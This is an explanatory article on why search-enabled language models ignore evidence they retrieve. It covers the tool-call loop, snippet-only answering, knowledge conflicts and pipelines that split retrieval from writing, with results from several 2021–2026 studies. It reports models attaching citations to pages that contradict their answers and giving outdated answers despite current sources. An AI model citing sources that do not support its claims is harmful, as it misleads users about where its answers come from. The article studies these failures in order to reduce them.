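# Why language models with search and other tools ignore the evidence they retrieve, and what separating retrieval from writing changes

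## How a language model retrieves evidence and answers in one pass

A tool-augmented language model can call outside programs, such as a web search engine or a calculator, and receive their output as text. Search gives the model access to facts newer than its training data or too obscure for it to have learned. But the model can find a page that settles the question and still give an answer that the page contradicts.

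*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, had access to OpenAI's own web search. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model ran one search, restricted to PayPal's website, got 18 results and opened none of the pages. It then answered that he was, citing an old article on PayPal's site. But Chriss had lost the job months before, and Enrique Lores had been chief executive since 1 March. PayPal (2026) had announced the change in a press release on 3 February, with Jamie Miller, the chief financial and operating officer, filling in until Lores started.

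### Writing from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses its context, which is all the text so far, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the process. For example, after "The chief executive of PayPal is", a model with training data from 2025 will probably give "Alex" a high probability.

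That probability comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Parametric knowledge is the knowledge stored in these weights, and a closed-book answer uses only this knowledge.

Parametric knowledge stops where the training data stops. Luna's reported cutoff is 16 February 2026, and the PayPal announcement came less than two weeks before that. Chriss had held the post for about two and a half years, so the training data presumably contained far more text naming Chriss as chief executive than naming Lores. The result was a stale answer, one that was once true but no longer is, and such answers read as fluently as current ones.

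### The tool-call loop

A model produces only text, so it cannot run a search itself. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model the user's question, together with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes.
2. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the inputs for it.
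3. The application reads the call and runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model the original question again, now followed by the tool call and the tool's output.
5. The model continues writing, and produces either the final answer or another tool call.

If a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model writes a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the input, a program returns 25 degrees, and the model writes a sentence with that figure in it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude models. With web search, the provider's servers usually run the tool, so one question can trigger several searches before any reply appears.

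The model receives retrieved evidence as more text in its context, alongside the instructions, the question and its own earlier output. The evidence changes the probabilities of the next tokens, but nothing in the process forces those tokens to agree with it.

Searching and reading are also separate calls. The documentation for OpenAI's *Web search* lists three actions: running a search, opening a page, and finding text within a page. A search typically returns titles, addresses and short snippets. The full text of a page enters the context only if the model makes another call to open it. In controlled experiments by Walters and colleagues, opening a page returned up to 40,000 characters at a time. A model that stops at the list of results has only the few lines from each page that the search engine chose.

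### Retrieval-augmented generation and the single pass

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the general name for fetching text and generating from it. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which paired a pre-trained language model with a "non-parametric memory", a store of documents outside the model's weights. This design was attractive because engineers could update the system's information by replacing the store, and people could inspect the passages it used. Basic RAG runs a search for every question, whereas a model with a search tool decides whether to search and what to search for.

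Both arrangements usually end the same way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the standard method as follows. Given a question q and a set of retrieved documents D, the system draws its answer y from a single probability distribution:

y ~ P(y | q, D)

Since the model writes token by token, this is a product of many smaller predictions:

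P(y | q, D) = P(y₁ | q, D) × P(y₂ | q, D, y₁) × P(y₃ | q, D, y₁, y₂) × …

This is single-pass integration. One generation reads the evidence and writes the final answer, with no separate product in between.

The weights do not appear in the formula, but they determine P, so parametric knowledge affects every factor. If D contains the name Lores but the weights make Chriss more likely, the two have opposing effects on the same prediction. The system never produces a separate statement of what the documents support that a person or program could compare with the answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that this leaves the model to resolve the conflict implicitly, and they call the result an "integration bottleneck".

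Token order also matters, because each token depends on the ones before it. Luna's reply on PayPal opened with "Yes", and the rest of the reply was conditioned on that word. Many current models write out some reasoning first, so they can commit to an answer later. But that reasoning is part of the same generation, and memory can influence it in the same way.

A model that searches many times still integrates the evidence in a single pass if it writes its answer directly from its context. Such a model, called a search agent, repeats the tool-call loop and chooses each query based on the results so far. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by search agents. The runs averaged about 65,000 tokens, of which about 49,000 were tool output. A search agent has a far larger D than a system that searches once, and its context also holds its own earlier queries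 and guesses.

### An early test of whether answers use the evidence

Researchers suspected that language models ignored the evidence they retrieved even before search agents existed. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". For each question, the system retrieved seven passages from Wikipedia, placed them before the question, and generated an answer from the combined text. It reached the top of the public leaderboard.

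The researchers then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia and generated the answers again. The score on ROUGE-L, which measures how far a text overlaps with human-written answers, fell from 24.42 to 24.20. They also showed that ROUGE-L is a poor measure of answer quality, since copying out the question five times scored higher than an existing retrieval system. Their human comparison is therefore stronger evidence. Volunteers preferred the answer based on the real passages in 40% of comparisons and the answer based on random passages in 33%, and called the rest ties. When the generator sampled its words more freely, volunteers slightly preferred the answers based on random passages, 37% to 31%.

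Krishna and colleagues offered two explanations, both about the data. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so the model could often answer from its weights. The human-written answers it learned from also shared little wording with the retrieved passages, and the researchers suspected that this taught the model to ignore the passages.

This result is out of date. The generator had 486 million parameters and was pre-trained on books published before 1919. Current models do use search. Walters and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in judging claims by 27 to 42 points in every configuration they tested. The method has lasted, though. Researchers can test whether a piece of evidence affects an answer by replacing the evidence with something irrelevant and seeing whether the answer changes.

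### Four points of failure

A language model must complete four steps to answer a question correctly from evidence, and each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

- **Finding.** The search has to return a source that contains the fact.
- **Opening.** If the fact is not in the snippet, the model has to open the page.
- **Locating.** The model has to pick out the right passage from the text now in its context.
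- **Influence.** The passage has to change the answer.

Finding the answer in a retrieved document can take some work. PayPal's press release connects three people with the post of chief executive: Chriss, who was leaving; Miller, who was filling in; and Lores, who would start on 1 March. To answer correctly in August, a model has to find the start date and compare it with the date in the prompt. Even then, it may still give the name it learned in training if that association is strong enough.

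Luna's run failed at the opening step, or possibly earlier. The model had restricted its search to PayPal's main site, which would normally exclude the announcement because PayPal published it on a newsroom site with a different domain. The published trace does not show whether any of the 18 results included the news.

Experiments can separate these steps by improving one and measuring the effect on the next. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) did this in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, using two agents built on open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents found rose 8.6 points, but accuracy rose only an estimated 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. They then placed a page with the answer at the top of the first list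 of results, and the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. The placement and delivery tests used only about 25 questions per agent, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but delivering a source's text clearly helped much more than listing the source.

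The same study also found a failure outside the four. In 19 of 51 runs where the decisive passage was in its context from the start, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit and never answered.

Liang and colleagues had annotators assign one root cause to each of their 1,243 failed runs. In 22.8% of them, the agent had never retrieved the decisive evidence. In the rest, the main error was in how the agent handled what it had, for example by settling too early on one candidate answer. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of all failures. For agents that searched a great deal, missing evidence was the root cause of 16% to 19% of failed runs, compared with 29% to 33% for those that searched least. But the agents that searched a great deal more often mishandled the candidates and conditions they had collected.

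These shares cover only failures that annotators could diagnose from the record of the run, which may leave out cases where the agent never came close to finding the evidence. The retrieved text can also contain the right name without anything to show that it is the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the agent had retrieved a document containing the answer. It attributes part of the apparent poor use of evidence to faults in the benchmarks and their grading.

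*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) also found that four agents used answer-supporting evidence between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time after retrieving it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This measure does not separate locating evidence from being influenced by it, since a passage the model overlooked and one it noticed but set aside both count as unused.

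*Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of financial research, distinguishes between whether a model can retrieve a fact and whether it uses that fact. As the surrounding text grew, a company disclosure had less effect on the model's judgment, yet the model could still retrieve the disclosure when asked for it directly. Asking a model to quote a fact is therefore a poor test of whether the fact affected its answer.

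A better search engine helps a model find evidence. Even when the search goes well, the model can fail to open the right source, locate the relevant passage, or use that passage in its answer, and only then is it accurate to say that the model ignores its evidence.

### Splitting the work

A decoupled pipeline gives the stages separate model calls, and people or programs can inspect what each call produces. There are three main designs:

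- **Extract then answer.** One call pulls the relevant passages e out of the documents, and another writes the answer from the extract, drawing y from P(y | q, e) in place of P(y | q, D).
- **Draft then revise.** The model writes a draft, a search gathers evidence on the claims in it, and a further call corrects the draft where the evidence disagrees.
- **Answer twice then combine.** The model produces one answer from memory and one from the documents, and a last step merges them or chooses between them.

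## Answering from search results without opening the source

Opening a source is the easiest of the four steps to observe because every opened page leaves a tool call in the log. Walters and colleagues used these logs to measure how often models answer from the list of search results alone, and how those answers compare with their other answers.

### Facts that changed after training

Their test set contains 225 facts that changed after Luna's training cutoff, the latest reported among the models. They cover drug labels, company finances, athletes' transfers, deaths, corporate appointments and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens. For example, the footballer Bernardo Silva moved from Manchester City to Real Madrid. For an open question, a model has to name Silva's current club, and for a claim check, it has to judge whether a sentence naming one of the two clubs is accurate. Since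 the researchers know the old value of each fact, they can tell a stale answer from other mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Luna first answered with OpenAI's own web search, as in the PayPal example. Walters and colleagues then repeated the test with frozen search results, using Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models. For each of 223 facts, every search returned the same ten results, whatever the query. These always included the page with the right answer, which the researchers inserted if the search engine had not ranked it in its top ten. A wrong answer therefore could not come from a badly worded query or a missing source.

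The table gives percentages. Accuracy leaves out replies in which the model declined to answer.

| Configuration | Episodes with no page opened | Accuracy, open questions | Accuracy, claim checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own web search | 53.6 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| Luna, frozen results | 9.9 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9 | 95.4 | 92.4 |
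| gemma-4-31b | 64.6 | 92.0 | 77.2 |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 56.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0 | 85.8 | 85.4 |

With frozen search results, accuracy on open questions ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%. Failures may be more common in ordinary chat, because most of the prompts required the reply to end with a fixed answer line. In a closed-book check, that requirement cut Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points compared with free prose.

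How often models opened pages varied far more than their accuracy. The share of search episodes in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna opened no page in more than half of its episodes with OpenAI's search but in only a tenth with the researchers' tools, so whether a model opens pages depends on the software around it as well as on the model itself.

### Why the snippet comparison is only an association

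Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers based only on search snippets were stale (87 of 1,366), compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened (8 of 632).

The models chose when to open a page, so the two groups of answers come from different mixtures of models and questions. The gemma configurations and qwen3-8b supply most of the snippet-only answers, and they may give more stale answers for other reasons. The subject matter also differs. Snippets contained the current value for 90% of the finance facts but only 8% of the drug-label facts, so drug questions more often required opening a page. Some questions are also harder for every model. The frozen runs gave stale answers in 12 of the 93 cases where Luna had given a stale answer with its own search, compared with 61 of the 1,215 where Luna had passed.

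The gap was larger for sports. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only sports answers were stale, compared with 2.1% of those that cited an opened page, though the 2.1% is just one answer out of 48. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet still gave the old club, and for 72% at least one gave the new club. A model that reads only the snippets may therefore see both names, with nothing to show which is current.

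Configurations that opened pages more often did not consistently score higher. gpt-oss-120b opened a page in 97% of episodes and gemma-4-31b in 35%. They did equally well on open questions, but gemma-4-31b scored 16 points lower on claim checks. Luna with its own search had the best score on claim checks, though it usually opened no pages.

### Unfaithful citations

A citation is unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the value the answer gives. Walters and colleagues requested sources with some of the open questions. Of the 33 citations attached to stale answers, 27 were unfaithful, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

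An answer can also be out of date because the page it cites is out of date. Checking the answer against that page would not catch the error, since the two agree.

Snippet-only answers contained unfaithful citations 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for answers that cited an opened page. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for stale answers. Answers that cited an opened page still accounted for 29 of the 102 unfaithful citations in these counts.

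A working link is weak evidence of where a claim came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran controlled tests. Only 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were made up. But for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims in search-based answers rested on search results that the answer did not cite. At least another 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page, and these claims scored lowest for factual accuracy.

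### Giving the model the page

Walters and colleagues tested whether access to the page makes a difference by taking 50 claims that named an athlete's former club and varying the evidence. The correct verdict was always "inaccurate". The table shows how often each model endorsed the outdated claim. The totals vary because some replies were empty.

| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
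|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25/50 | 5/30 | 1/50 |
| Menu of search results | 14/50 | 11/47 | 16/49 |
| Page placed in the prompt | 0/50 | 1/50 | 8/49 |

When gemma-4-31b had the menu, it never opened a page and endorsed 14 stale claims. It endorsed none when the athlete's Wikipedia page was in the prompt, so it could use the evidence when given it.

This test still changes more than one thing. Putting the page in the prompt also removes the other nine results, some of which mention the old club. The researchers had also saved only about four of the ten pages on each menu, so gpt-oss-20b and qwen3-8b could not always open the page they picked.

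qwen3-8b is harder to explain. It endorsed one stale claim with no evidence and 16 with the menu, so the search results seem to have made it worse. It may have declined to confirm most claims when it had nothing to go on, and then accepted the old club once a snippet named it. Even with the right page in its prompt, it endorsed eight. Those eight are failures to locate the evidence or to be influenced by it, since there was nothing left to open.

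A second experiment reduced the distance between the question and the evidence. In a search agent's context, the question comes first and the text of each opened page is added after it. Walters and colleagues reran 157 failed checks in which the model had to find the one stale line in a short fact sheet, this time repeating the whole prompt after every page the model opened. The models passed 41 of them, or 26%. The rate ranged from 1 of 22 for gemma-4-31b to 11 of 34 for gpt-oss-20b and 4 of 7 for gemma-4-31b with reasoning. The study reports no rerun of the same failures in the original format, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the 41.

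### Forcing the model to read

A program can also require the model to read a passage in full before answering. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) tested this rule on GPT-5-mini with three sets of questions, where each question needs facts from several passages. Each search returned snippets of five passages, and the model could call a tool to read any of them in full. Without the rule, at its lowest reasoning setting, the model answered 22% to 62% of questions without reading any passage in full, depending on the set. Under the rule, the program rejected any answer the model gave before reading a passage and told it to read a promising one first.

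On the questions where the model had skipped reading, accuracy rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points, including a rise from 22.5% to about 37% on the hardest set. Across all questions, accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.4 points. This is better evidence than the comparison of snippet-only and integrated answers, because the same model answered the same questions with and without the rule.

Supplying the text without having the model request it worked less well. When the model tried to answer too early, the program inserted the top-ranked passage into the context as an ordinary message. Accuracy was unchanged on one set, rose 3.9 points on another and fell 7.4 points on the third. Roh and Han tentatively suggest that the act of requesting a passage itself matters. This seems to conflict with the result for gemma-4-31b, but in that test Walters and colleagues supplied a page that settled the question before the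 model began. Roh and Han inserted a single passage, which was often not enough, after the model had already tried to answer.

The rule helps only models that skip reading. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini usually read without the rule. In samples of 100 questions, adding the rule did not improve its score on one set and lowered it by 7 and 4 points on the others. Some runs reached their step limit because of the extra reads. More reasoning does not always lead to more reading. When Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a thinking budget, it skipped reading more often on all three sets, and its accuracy fell.

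Removing the snippets would be a poor fix, because they help an agent decide what to read. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) tested an agent that chooses which sections of documents to open. Without snippets, its accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 points, even though it made more calls.

### Unread reports from other tools

The same failure occurs with tools other than search. Many agent systems save a long tool output to a file instead of pasting it into the context, and the model opens the parts it needs. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied the downsides of this approach with PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water solutions. Agents wrote input files for the simulator, ran it, and used the results to answer 158 multiple-choice questions.

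In one condition, the simulator's report went straight into the agent's context, truncated at 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents with line numbers and had to open the sections it wanted. In both conditions, the agent could also have the simulator write chosen values to a second file, with more digits than in the report.

With the table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, and usually answered from the second file. One question asked for the pH after a reaction, which the report gave as 2.751 and the second file as 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750, a wrong option.

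PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could re-run all 11,007 simulations and check where each answer went wrong. The table covers the questions with numerical answers. Each row after the first counts only the runs that passed the row above.

| Percentage of runs | GPT-5.2, report in context | GPT-5.2, table of contents | GPT-5.1, report in context | GPT-5.1, table of contents |
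|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed the right value | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| Saw that value | 96.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 85.3 |
| Answered correctly | 95.3 | 82.4 | 94.4 | 85.3 |

The agents computed the right value about as often with the table of contents as with the report in context, but they saw it and answered with it less often. Overall accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant after correction for testing five models. A more tightly controlled test also found a drop for GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues stopped the model after its first successful simulation on 131 questions, then continued from that point three times with each format. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in context and 61.8% with the table of contents.

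The agents lost accuracy because of which file they chose, and an instruction to round correctly did not help. With an instruction to treat the report as the authoritative source and not answer from their own files, they opened the report almost every time, and about 99% of those that saw the right value answered correctly. GPT-5.2 regained its full accuracy, while GPT-5.1 stayed about five points short.

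Memory had little to do with these errors, because the two files held the same value and no model scored above 46.2% without the simulator. The models read a convenient substitute instead of the source, much as a search agent does when it reads only the search snippets.

The size of the loss depends on the task and the model. Many wrong options differed from the right one only in the last digit, so the task penalizes cut-off numbers severely. If cut-off answers count as correct, GPT-5.2's loss shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.8 in the logged runs, but GPT-5.1's only shrinks from 10.8 to 8.5. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed no detectable net loss. Sonnet skipped the report in only about a tenth of runs. GPT-5.4 skipped it often, but also computed the right value more often with the table of contents, which offset the harm.

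### Errors in the search itself

In experiments added to *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) in August 2026, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 288 questions whose answers had changed after training, such as who currently runs a company. Each model used its provider's search, with at most two searches per question, and accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 71.4%.

Two annotators then sorted a sample of 75 wrong answers per model. They blamed the wording of the query in 39% to 47% of cases and the quality of the sources in 40% to 53%. Only 7% to 16% were evidence-integration failures, in which the search returned good evidence but the answer did not reflect it. In one of these, a model looked up a list of Olympic host cities that included Paris in 2024 and still named Tokyo as the latest host. The percentages for GPT-5 add up to 106.8, so at least one is wrong, but the other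 three models show the same pattern.

Kale's models searched the live web and could miss the right page altogether. Walters and colleagues instead gave their models a fixed list of results that always included the right page, whatever the query, so the most common failures in Kale's sample could not happen.

The categories are also weighted toward the earlier stages, because Kale's annotators recorded the earliest failure that was enough to explain the error. If a model wrote a vague query and then misread a useful result, the error counted as a query failure. Outdated results counted as a source failure, even if the model could have noticed the date. The annotators worked from the search results and snippets, and they had no category for failing to open a page. If the answer was on a page that the model never opened, and the snippet left it out, that page could look like a poor source.

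The two studies' results are more similar than their shares of errors suggest, because those shares don't measure how common the errors are. If we leave out GPT-5 and the questions on which the models did not search, Kale's integration failures come to roughly 2% to 5% of all questions. Walters and colleagues found stale answers at rates between 1.3% and 6.4%, depending on how much the model had read. The models and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but both sets of results are consistent with a failure that affects a few answers in every hundred. Kale's models also made many other mistakes, so integration failures were a smaller share of their errors.

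How often agents fail because they never found the evidence can depend on whether unanswered runs are counted. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, five of six agents had never retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question in 51.6% to 64.1% of their errors. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, the share was 48.0%. Those figures include runs that ended without an answer. When only completed answers count, Kimi's share falls to 24.4%, and most of its errors are failures to use what it had found.

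Kale also built a simple alternative to the models' own search. A program sent each question to Google and took the titles and snippets of the top two results. The model summarised them in one call and answered from the summary in another. Accuracy rose to between 85.3% and 90.9%, even though the pipeline never opened a page. Snippets are enough when they contain the current answer. But the pipeline also searched for every question, whereas the models had skipped the search on 6% to 13% of questions and got all of those wrong. It also used a different search engine and added a separate summarising step, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from splitting the work.

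## When a remembered answer competes with the retrieved one

A model can read the right page and still give the answer it learned in training. A knowledge conflict occurs when the model's parametric knowledge and the retrieved evidence support different answers, as with Chriss and Lores in the PayPal example.

Early experiments on such conflicts seem to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. Models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment, but followed the document about 96% of the time in one from 2023.

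### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They then took questions the model answered correctly and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

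They measured this with a memorization ratio:

M = o / (o + s)

Here o is how often the model gives the original answer, and s is how often it gives the substituted one. Replies with any other answer do not count.

Longpre and colleagues report that the model went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases after fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of Google search queries, and in up to 75% after fine-tuning on questions about news articles. They do not state the 47% average in their text.

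The model mainly fell back on answers it had seen during fine-tuning. On held-out questions from Natural Questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the answer also appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% when it did not. Larger versions of T5 relied on memory more. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% with 60 million parameters to at least 50% with 11 billion. Fine-tuning on less relevant passages also raised the ratio, which fits what Krishna and colleagues suspected, that poorly matched passages teach a model to ignore its evidence. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, the ratio for familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

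In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested eight chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked each model a question without giving it any evidence and had it write its answer with some background. They then gave it a passage that supported a different answer.

They made some of these passages by swapping names, as Longpre and colleagues had done, but this often left clues to the original answer. In one passage, London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. They made the other passages by having ChatGPT write fluent text from scratch.

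When the passages had swapped names, the models often kept their remembered answers. When the passages were fluent and addressed the same kind of question, ChatGPT kept them only 3.7% of the time, GPT-4 8.9% and Google's PaLM 2 15.8%. ChatGPT's result matches the 96% in the contradiction. Since the same models responded so differently to the two kinds of passage, the quality of the evidence must explain much of the gap between the studies, and the change from T5 to newer models cannot explain all of it.

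The models gave their remembered answer more often when one of the passages supported it. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 65.4% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50.3% of the time when one supported it and two contradicted it. With one passage on each side, the share reached 80% for questions about the most popular subjects. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found a similar tendency in earlier models, which favoured the original answer when only some of the passages had been changed to give a different one.

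Real search results are often mixed in this way. The sports snippets, for example, named both an athlete's old club and the new one. A model that remembers the old club can find support for it in such evidence.

### A lone document and an answer already stated

Jeripity Venkata explains the older results by sorting conflicts into three situations, or "regimes":

- The model sees a single document, and nothing else brings up its own answer. The quality of the document matters most.
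- The model's own answer is also in play, because the model has already stated it or because another passage supports it. How well the model knows the fact matters most.
- The task tells the model which source to use. This instruction outweighs everything else.

Both older studies fall mainly in the first situation, and under the framework, their results differ because their passages differed in quality. Jeripity Venkata did not test this explanation directly, because every document in the new experiments was a single plain sentence. The comparison by Xie and colleagues is still the best evidence for it.

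The new experiments did test the other two situations, using five models and 450 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages. Most of the questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type and put it in a confident sentence. One sentence named the film director John Farrow as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a series made decades after he died.

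In the first condition, the prompt contained the false sentence and then the question. In the second, the conversation began with the model's earlier answer to the question, and a new message then gave the false sentence and asked the question again. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in percent. The last two columns split the results of the second condition by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page gets.

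| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Least-viewed third | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

Four of the five models followed the document much less often after stating an answer of their own. A pipeline that drafts an answer before searching puts the model in a similar position. DeepSeek V3, though, kept its own answer in only about a fifth of its replies, and in about a quarter it gave neither its own answer nor the document's.

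The experiment does not isolate the effect of the earlier answer, because the second prompt also began with the words "New source disagrees". That warning could make a model more cautious even if it had never answered. A third version dropped the warning and used a single message that reported the model's earlier answer and then gave the false sentence. GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that an earlier answer influences a model more when it appears in the model's own turn of the conversation. This is plausible, but the third version changed the wording as well as the structure.

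The documents were also always false, so following them could never make a model's answer correct. Without a document, the models answered between 39.6% and 62.0% of the questions correctly, so many of the conflicts were between two wrong answers.

Models kept their remembered answers more often for well-known facts. In a regression, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views cut the odds of following the document by 31% to 40%, although the result for Gemini did not hold up in every analysis. This tendency is partly reasonable, since a model has more reason to doubt a sentence that contradicts something it has seen thousands of times. But when a well-known fact changes, the same tendency can lead the model to keep the outdated answer.

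PopQA provides little evidence about that case, because its facts rarely change. Jeripity Venkata used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a rough measure of how settled the facts about it were, and found no effect. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reported that altered passages shifted models' answers less for facts that change than for facts that never do. If this held generally, retrieval would help least with changing facts, where it is most needed.

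Augenstein also warned against relying on artificial tests. They overestimate how often models reject a document, and direct conflicts are rare in the text that real searches return.

### Telling the model which source to use

The largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's study came from changing the instructions. The same five models answered 100 of the questions twice and were shown the same false sentence both times. One prompt told them to use only the document, while the other told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

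With the first prompt, whenever a model gave one of the two answers, it gave the document's. With the second, the share of replies giving the document's answer fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 12% for Gemini, 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. These percentages exclude replies that gave neither answer. With those included, the shares for the second prompt range from about 5% to 63%.

Gemini almost always followed the false sentence after stating its own answer, but rarely did when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. This shows that it follows the document by default but can disregard it when told to. The instruction had much less effect on the two open-weight models, Llama and DeepSeek.

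But each prompt told the model which source to trust instead of asking it to work out which was right. Since every document was false, "use your own knowledge" could not make a model abandon a correct document. On the PayPal question, the same instruction would favour the remembered answer, Chriss.

The test was also very short, with one sentence of evidence and usually one name as the answer. A search agent's run can be far longer, and the model has to keep following an instruction given at the start through many tool results. Longer tasks also tend to need both retrieved evidence and memory. An analysis of PayPal's strategy under its current chief executive, for example, needs the name from a recent page and probably much background from memory. A rule that always favors one source does not fit such a task, and these experiments do not test whether models can apply a rule that varies from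 fact to fact.

### Conflicts between tools and memory

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, extended the idea of a knowledge conflict to all kinds of tools. They define a tool-memory conflict as any case in which

f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

where f(q) is the model's answer to question q from memory and f(q; T) is its answer with a set of tools T. They prompted each model to answer once using only memory and once using only tools, and compared the two answers. The questions came from well-known tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

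Their seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the table, the first four columns of figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Conflicts | Only tool answer right | Only memory right | Both wrong | Memory bias | Tool bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
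| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 37.3 | 35.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 | 24.5 | 0.1 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 | 16.4 | 0.2 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 | 51.4 | 0.0 |

The text gives the average conflict rate as 49.8%, but the seven rates in the table average 39.9%.

The definition of a conflict includes disagreements caused by tool misuse. If a model sends a calculator the wrong numbers and gets a useless result, its two answers differ and the question counts as a conflict. Cheng and colleagues list such misuse among the causes. Misuse probably explains most of the high rates at the bottom of the table, where the tool-based answer was wrong in at least 90% of conflicts. Those models mainly had trouble using tools, so we can learn little from their rates about how they weigh good evidence against memory.

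For the last two columns, the researchers then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict. Memory bias is the probability that the model chooses the remembered answer when only the tool-based one is right. Tool bias is the probability of the opposite mistake. A model that chose at random would score 50 on both.

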